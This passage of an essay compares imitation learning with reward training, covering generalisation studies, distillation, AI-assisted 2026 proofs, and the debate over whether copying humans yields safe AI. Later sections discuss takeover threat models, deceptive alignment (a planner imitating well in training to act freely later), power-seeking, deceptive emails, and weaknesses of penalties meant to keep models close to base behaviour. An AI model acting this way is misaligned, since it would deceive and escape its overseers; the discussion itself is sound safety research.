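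The order of training problems may matter too. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries will almost never be rewarded. If it first practises on easier problems that need the same techniques, its success rate on the hard one may rise to 1 in 50, and it can then learn from that problem directly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with such a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model could do. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result. They suggested that the methods they tested explore too little, and that letting a model act over many turns and see the consequences might help.

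### Examples and rewards when the rules change

The pass@k studies test models on the kinds of problem they trained for. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules between training and testing. In its card game, the model receives four cards and must combine their numbers to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the instructions gave the new values.

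During training, a model dealt a king, a seven, a five and a two could reach 24 by adding them up, since the king counted as 10. Under the new rule the king counts as 13, so the sum is 27. A model that reads the instructions and can do arithmetic may find (7 − 5) × 13 − 2 instead, while one that has learned to write 10 whenever it sees a king will fail.

Chu and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, fine-tuned it on examples, and then continued either with more examples or with rewards. They used a navigation task as well, in which the training runs used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". For the versions in which the model received text instead of pictures, the results under the changed rules were:

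| | Before the extra training | After more examples | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, games won | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The collapse in navigation is a severe case of a clone learning a habit that worked throughout its training data. Every training example used compass directions, so the model could achieve a low log loss without checking which directions the instructions asked for. The reward-trained model was also trained on only one set of rules, but it kept its ability to follow others. However, its gain in the card game was only 3.5 percentage points.

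Unlike fine-tuning, reward training let the model revise an answer after the checking program gave feedback on it, as well as using rewards. The model therefore practised finding and correcting its own mistakes. Chu and colleagues found that reward training depended on the earlier fine-tuning, which taught the model to write answers in a consistent format.

Better examples may reduce the difference. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) traces part of it to the training data and proposes filtering the examples used for fine-tuning. It also cites evidence that small models can sometimes reason better after copying a stronger model than after reinforcement learning. The collapse that Chu and colleagues saw is therefore good evidence against fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples but weaker evidence against imitation in general.

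### Learning from a stronger model

Training a model to copy a stronger one is called distillation. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had learned from long written solutions by DeepSeek-R1. It solved more problems than the base model however many attempts each was allowed, so imitation had enabled the model to solve new problems, whereas reward training had only made it more reliable. The new methods came from DeepSeek-R1, however, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning.

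A student that learns only from its teacher's solutions has the weakness of any clone, because it never sees what to do after a mistake of its own. On-policy distillation corrects the student on its own answers. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates the probability that it would have given to each token the student chose. Training reduces the average, over many such answers, of:

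Σ [log q(token) − log p(token)]

Here q is the student's probability and p is the teacher's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it only 0.01, that token adds log 50, or about 3.9, and training makes the student less likely to write it. A token to which both give 0.5 adds nothing. The procedure resembles DAgger with the teacher as the demonstrator. Because the teacher is a program, it can supply probabilities for every token the student writes.

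This feedback is much more detailed than a reward. A check for right or wrong gives at most one bit for an answer of 1,000 tokens and does not show where the error is in a wrong answer, whereas the teacher supplies 1,000 separate numbers. But the sum is smallest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the method can pass on abilities but does not create new ones. Someone has to produce a capable teacher first, by reward training or some other means.

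Distillation also makes it harder to tell where a finished model's skills came from. A company can train one model by reward in mathematics and another in programming, then distil both into a third. The third model learns only by imitation, but its skills depend on the rewards used to train the first two. Even base models no longer imitate only people, since recent training data includes text written by other models.

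### The proofs of autumn 2026

By late 2026, models first trained to predict text were solving famous problems that no person had solved. In September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) notes that mathematicians had been trying to settle the question for about 90 years. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, its AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

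On 6 October OpenAI released 706 more results at once (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. That is far too little for billions of random attempts, so the system must have had a reasonable chance of success on each attempt at the problems it solved.

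Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. Waves can focus very strongly for a moment, and the conjecture, which dates from 1991, limits how strongly they can do so on average over time. People had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to Yang Liang's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, the new proof depends on a newly constructed auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and the Lean version a day later.

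The same announcement, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula grows exponentially with the number of variables. Most specialists believed it, and hundreds of papers assumed it.

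A model that only continued human text in the most probable way would have treated the hypothesis as true, and sharpening its probabilities would have made it more confident. This system began as an imitator but disproved one of its sources' assumptions, although Silver and Sutton had argued that imitators inherit such assumptions. It could do so because a proof can be checked regardless of what most authors believe.

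### The Riemann hypothesis

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which sets a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

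*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a much simpler setting, and he found the right place to try them on the real problem. He writes that from then on Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument is based on one that the mathematician Stepanov had used on a related problem, but an essential ingredient of Stepanov's argument has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Claude proposed to imitate that ingredient with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. To study the primes up to X, the chain would need about √X links, or about 1,000 for the primes up to a million.

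Other AI results led up to this one. In August an unreleased version of Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a new theorem about the function at its centre, which Anthropic described as an unintended by-product. In October AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the function's zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie. Human experts have since worked through that proof, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alpöge's timeline starts with one of OpenAI's results of 6 October and ends on 16 November.

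### What the proofs show about copying

The proofs show that a model that began by imitating people can go beyond what people know. They also weaken one of Byrnes's reasons for doubting imitation, which was that mathematicians in early 2026 thought models had produced no useful new concepts. The auxiliary equation and the chain of lifts both look like new ideas, but it is less clear how useful they are. Williams reports that the Riemann proof is still too long and rough for mathematicians to say whether it contains ideas they can use elsewhere.

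The work on the Riemann hypothesis does not refute Byrnes's main claim, which is about frozen weights. Knowledge accumulated over about six weeks, but much of it was in published results and a mathematician's memory. Alpöge's account does not establish whether Claude's weights changed during that time.

The proofs also do not show what imitation alone could have achieved. OpenAI's October release includes ten summaries of the model's reasoning and figures on how many problems it attempted, but does not describe how the company trained the model. There is also a dispute over what human work the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof learned from. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions and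 got no answer, Willison reports. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not looked at the pair's private data. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but adds that nothing proves their work trained the model behind the proof.

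One can read the proofs as the product of imitation. On this reading, the base model had already learned enough to produce each step with some small probability, and reward training made good steps common enough to form a complete proof. The small-model studies support this. So does the Riemann proof, because it combines Stepanov's method and theta lifts, which were both in the literature, and imitators can combine known techniques.

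Rewards may instead have supplied something the human record lacked. Finished papers contain few examples of someone abandoning a failed approach, whereas a model rewarded for correct answers gets a lot of practice at doing so. That practice could have taught it to keep working on a problem for hours and to judge which approaches were promising. The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis fits this explanation better, because the system had to pursue a conclusion that it had little reason to expect from its sources.

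The two readings differ less than they seem to, as the 20-step proof illustrates. A base model might be able to produce every step and still have no practical chance of combining them. Training on rewards alone would do no better, because a network that started from random weights would almost never receive one.

A direct test would give the base model the same problems, Lean checker and amount of computing as the finished system, using a sampler like Karan and Du's. If the base model found a substantial share of the proofs, that would show it had already learned most of what they required through imitation. Finding almost none would show that reward training had made the practical difference, though the steps might still have come from human text. Only the companies can run this test, because the base models are not public.

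The results also come from a subject in which a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Williams says this skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

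## Whether exact imitation is a cheaper or safer route

The systems that produced those proofs are not copies of any particular person. Even if a faithful copy of a person could reach general intelligence, a company that only wants results has little reason to build one unless copying costs less than the alternatives. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, are interested in copying mainly because it might be safer.

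Paul Christiano describes the appeal of imitation in *Against mimicry*, where he calls an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it a "copycat". If the user would never plan to take over the world, an accurate copycat wouldn't either, and nobody would have to write down the user's values first. Reinforcement learning doesn't provide this assurance, because a system rewarded for profit may find methods that no decent person would use. Even Yudkowsky, who doubts most plans for safe AI, accepts that an exact copy of a person would be as trustworthy as that person.

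But Cohen wanted his copied household to stop other people from building dangerous AI, so the copies would have to be ready before anyone built it.

### What a copy would cost

In 2019 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, argued that the copies would probably arrive too late. Many different programs would count as generally intelligent, but very few would accurately copy a given group of people, so a copy is much harder to find. Making one also requires expensive recordings of those people. A developer who only wants general intelligence can stop at any program that learns well, and that program can then learn what it needs about people by itself.

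Cohen replied that Dai was comparing a general learner that knew nothing yet with a predictor that had already learned about particular people. He said developers could first train a good general predictor, which would then learn about the household just as efficiently. He also thought the two systems would need similar knowledge. An agent acting in the world has to model people, because they are an important part of it, and a copy of the household has to model what its members believe about the world. The agent then has the extra work of choosing a plan.

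Dai next argued that a copy has to model people in more detail than an agent with a goal does. The agent can model them as roughly as its goal allows. A self-driving car needs to predict that a pedestrian may step off the kerb, but not what the pedestrian is thinking about. A copy has to account for anything that affects the person's output, such as a photograph that brings back a memory and changes what they type next. Training by prediction does not separate such details from the person's values and reasoning, so the copy may use much of its capacity on things that nobody wants from it. Dai also noted that reinforcement learning had reached human level in multiplayer games before imitation had.

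Cohen conceded that tasks such as chess and driving do not require a model of a person. He thought multiplayer games were a special case, because a program that plays against copies of itself can use its own policy as a model of the other players. He also expected an imperfect copy to miss mostly harmless quirks, because what people do at work depends mainly on the task. An agent trying to take over the world, unlike a copy, would also have to predict how people would react to many plans it might never carry out.

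Cohen supposed that an ideal reinforcement learner needs h time steps to learn to predict human behaviour and h + d steps to take over the world, and he believed that d was much smaller than h. Solomonoff induction trained on people's actions would also need about h steps, after which it could do their work as well as they could. If h were 1,000 and d were 10, the imitator would be ready at step 1,000 and the reinforcement learner could take over the world at step 1,010. A careful team could extend this very small lead if it had more data or computing power than its rivals.

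Dai doubted that the dangerous agent would need the full h steps. It might find a way to kill everyone with only a rough idea of how people reason, knowing little about human values except that people would oppose it. If 300 steps were enough, the careful team would need more than three times its rivals' resources to finish first. Dai added that a copy would be worse than the ideal reinforcement learner at many tasks. To write a deceptive email, the copy has to model a person imagining the target, while the reinforcement learner can model the target directly and test thousands of emails on that model. Cohen agreed, but said his plan needed only human-level work.

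Developments since 2019 partly support both views. Predicting human text has been a very effective first step towards broad ability, as one would expect if a general predictor is no harder to build than other kinds of AI. But it has not led to accurate copies of individuals. Digital twins built on models with vast knowledge of people in general still capture the differences between individuals poorly, which supports Dai's view that a faithful copy is a much smaller target. Developers have also had little reason to pursue that accuracy, since training by reward improves a model's results without it.

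### When the closest match is the wrong one

Christiano thinks the copycat has a more basic problem than cost, but he first answers some simpler objections. Although a person is never in an AI's position, they can operate the machine by remote control, so that their actions take the same form as the AI's. If the work is too difficult to do that way, an earlier AI can help the person, and the next AI can learn to imitate the two together.

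The serious difficulty, in his view, is that a machine may be able to do a task but not in the way a person does it. Suppose a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95 per cent of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5 per cent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best if it knocks the pile over every time.

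The log loss has the same effect in a slightly modified example. Treat each attempt as a single action, and suppose that the robot can manage a three-second stack once in 1,000 attempts. If it fails in the other 999, its average loss on the person's record is about 6.56. If it instead stacks the blocks slowly 95 per cent of the time and fails 4.9 per cent of the time, its loss is higher, at about 6.71. The slow stacks do not reduce the loss because the person's record contains nothing like them.

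Something similar could happen with text. A mathematician might usually write a short proof and occasionally give up. A model that could only find a long proof might match her record better by always giving up than by writing one.

Christiano concludes that developers cannot promise that a copycat will never do anything its user wouldn't do. He adds that they should not want to, since a slow stack is what the user needs from this robot. He suggests falling back on maximisation, either by inferring the person's goal and pursuing it or by having someone score the machine's actions. Both options bring back some of the risks that copying was meant to avoid.

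Cohen disagreed, arguing that an imitator would still learn every human ability it could, and that anyone who wants it to solve the task in another way is asking for a different kind of safe AI. This is a reasonable answer when the machine is only slightly less capable than the person. But Christiano was mainly concerned with imitating a person who has AI assistants. As the assistants improve, they and the person together will eventually do things that the imitator cannot.

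### Whether an imitator might plan too well

A copy could also go wrong by exceeding the person's abilities in a harmful way. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger argued that a flexible model trained on human decisions should learn something close to the process that produced them, including planning, but probably not exactly the right process. The resulting AI might plan towards goals its makers did not intend, and seek power or resources because these help with almost any goal.

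Krueger gives the example of a model that plans without any limit copying a person who plans only a limited time ahead. Suppose the person is a shopkeeper who thinks about the coming week and goes home once she has made a decent living. "Make as much money as possible" is a shorter description than one that includes her habits and her idea of enough. A learner that prefers simple explanations might therefore attribute much more ambitious planning to her than she actually does.

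Cohen answered that the record of her behaviour would rule this out. The hypothesis that she plans with superhuman skill toward some goal predicts actions she never took, so a learner that updates the weights on its hypotheses as the ideal learner does would quickly discard it. Krueger called this a very good argument but was unsure whether it settled the matter for neural networks, which seem to learn partly in leaps. A network might first learn to plan in general and only later learn the limits and shortcuts of human planning, and it could be dangerous in between. He also allowed that small errors might be harmless and that engineers could choose a type of model that is unlikely to plan.

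*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025, *AI Magazine*) addresses this argument and five others. Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell from a person. Training a capable learner to be indistinguishable from people should make this outcome less likely, so they expect anyone who predicts it to justify every step carefully.

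In their reply to Krueger, Cohen and Hutter point out that a predictor has to fit the whole record. A model in which people act like people in most situations but like perfect planners in a few would be needlessly complicated. The record also couldn't be limited to perfectly planned actions, because nobody knows how to recognise them. Perfect planning in the dangerous sense would include seizing control of the world so that nothing could interfere, and no one has ever worked that way, even on a task they cared about very much. Even someone who spends hours choosing the words of a paper is easy to distinguish from someone who would seize control of the world before writing it. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learner to correct a wrong description of a person if a small change would make it right.

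They give a different answer to Yudkowsky's point that a system that can simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Part of the imitator might work out which emails and payments would get some computers manufactured. But the computers get made only if something sends the emails, and the imitator worked out the plan only to predict what a person would do next.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that a network contains a planner with its own goal, which imitates people well during training so that it can act freely later. They see little reason for such a planner to believe in a future beyond the current calculation, because training rewards only the next prediction. The planner's only useful job would be to approve a forecast from another part of the network, and they remark that "a rock could do that". Further training should therefore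 put the planner's part of the network to better use. They are less confident in this last argument, because it depends on the network's design.

The historical evidence in their main argument, that nobody has taken control of humanity, is weaker than it looks because no one has had a million fast copies of themselves to do it with. Some people would probably try if they did. The claim that few people would accept extinction doesn't depend on past opportunities in the same way, but even if it is true, a copy could keep everyone alive and rule them badly.

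Their argument also requires the imitation to remain good in situations the record doesn't cover. Clones often fail in such situations, but the cloned cars stopped or crashed rather than pursuing a goal more effectively than the driver. To cause a catastrophe, a copy would have to retain or exceed human ability while losing human restraint. Krueger describes one way this might happen but does not show that it is likely.

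Cohen and Hutter do not extend their conclusion to agents trained by reward to plan over long periods, which they regard as a serious extinction risk. They suggest regulating the two kinds of system separately. Their argument does not cover the leading language models, because those models have had reward training. Developers commonly penalise such a model for departing too far from the base model, hoping it will keep the base model's human-like behaviour.

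*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) showed that this penalty is not a reliable safeguard. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor has little evidence of what a person would do, so it assigns some probability even to actions the person would never take. If it assigns a harmful action a probability of 0.01, an agent that always takes that action incurs a penalty of log 100, or about 4.6, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

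### Copying someone who is still learning

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Cole Wyeth proposed a plan that uses imitation repeatedly. A person would take advice from a slightly more capable AI, under rules designed to keep the advice from doing harm. Engineers would record what the two did together and train an imitator on the record. The imitator would then take the person's place and consult a slightly better adviser, and so on. Wyeth relied on Cohen and Hutter's argument to support the claim that the copying step is safe.

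Steven Byrnes objected that each copying step would lose the person's ability to keep learning. He later illustrated this in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* by imagining a country of geniuses sealed in a data centre for a century. People in that position would emerge with new sciences and schools of philosophy. Byrnes accepts that future language models might reproduce what such a group could do in a minute, but not what it could do in 100 years.

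Adding a separate learning system to the imitator would mean that imitation was no longer the only source of its behaviour. Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns *Pac-Man* from people who were kind to the ghosts. If it is then trained by reinforcement, with the game's score as its reward, it will soon stop being kind to them. Cohen and Hutter's argument would apply to the program only before this further training. Byrnes therefore argues that an imitator without such a system is probably safe but cannot learn enough, and that Wyeth would need a new argument for the safety of one that can.

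Wyeth replied that he wanted neither. He had in mind a system trained only by imitation, but with better methods, so that it would stay faithful to a person for longer. Since people learn, a faithful copy of a person would learn too, in the way the person does.

Before Byrnes suggested his test for recorded learning histories, he proposed a chess version. A network would train on the progress of the self-taught program AlphaZero up to an Elo rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, and would then have to keep improving to 3,500 with its weights frozen. Byrnes was confident that the network would fail. Wyeth agreed that it would fail with present methods, but thought a future imitator would succeed if it had a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero would have needed.

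Cohen had run into a version of this problem in his discussion with Dai. Copies running much faster than people would read far more than their demonstrators could. Demonstrators supplying new training data might have time to review only the last hundred or so exchanges, so the imitator would learn to act like someone who had forgotten the rest. Cohen withdrew his earlier suggestion that the copies could learn new skills from a textbook, but still thought they could do the other work he had in mind.

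Wyeth gave a more detailed answer after Byrnes published his 2026 post. He agreed that a frozen network learning only from its context would probably not be enough, and that an imitator would need a strong learning algorithm from the start. But training by imitation could adjust that algorithm until it learned as the person does. Suppose engineers write a general learning procedure with many adjustable settings and have a record of Joe studying category theory for a month. They could search for the settings that make the procedure best predict Joe's behaviour throughout the month, including his early mistakes and later progress. When the record ends, the procedure keeps running and changing its own weights, without any reward from the engineers.

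Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle if human learning was among the procedures that the settings could produce. Wyeth's reply therefore shows that a system can go on learning without a goal that engineers added separately, but not that anyone could find the right settings. Byrnes's objection to the resources such searches require still applies. A good match during the month also would not be enough to ensure safety. Two procedures might predict Joe equally well in that time and then lead to very different people after ten years, for the same reason that two policies can agree on every recorded action and differ in a fire.

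Byrnes then asked why Wyeth would need the rest of his plan. If Wyeth had a faithful copy of Joe that could learn, Byrnes argued, he could run a million copies at 100 times human speed and have them work on making AI safe. Wyeth answered that it might be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, since no human has lived that long and it is unclear what the right behaviour would be. He agreed that running many copies for shorter periods would be powerful, but expected them to be much less capable than systems that are easier to build. He also wanted a way to go beyond human ability.

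In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), Wyeth suspects that imitation with very large networks is not safe by default, partly because predicting a person can take more intelligence than being one. To make prediction easier, he would give the network recordings of the person's brain activity. Fully up-to-date recordings would let the network read off a decision the person had just made, so he would supply older and older recordings as training went on. He would also start from an untrained network instead of a large language model, so that it would be less likely to begin much smarter than the person.

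Pure imitation gives up the head start that makes current models cheap to adapt. Wyeth expects it to cost more than a constant multiple of what it costs to train a huge model and then reward it for results. If governments or companies paused the more dangerous research, the copies could use the time to work on alignment. Without a pause, the copies would have to find safe ways to improve themselves fast enough to keep up, which Wyeth thinks would be very hard.
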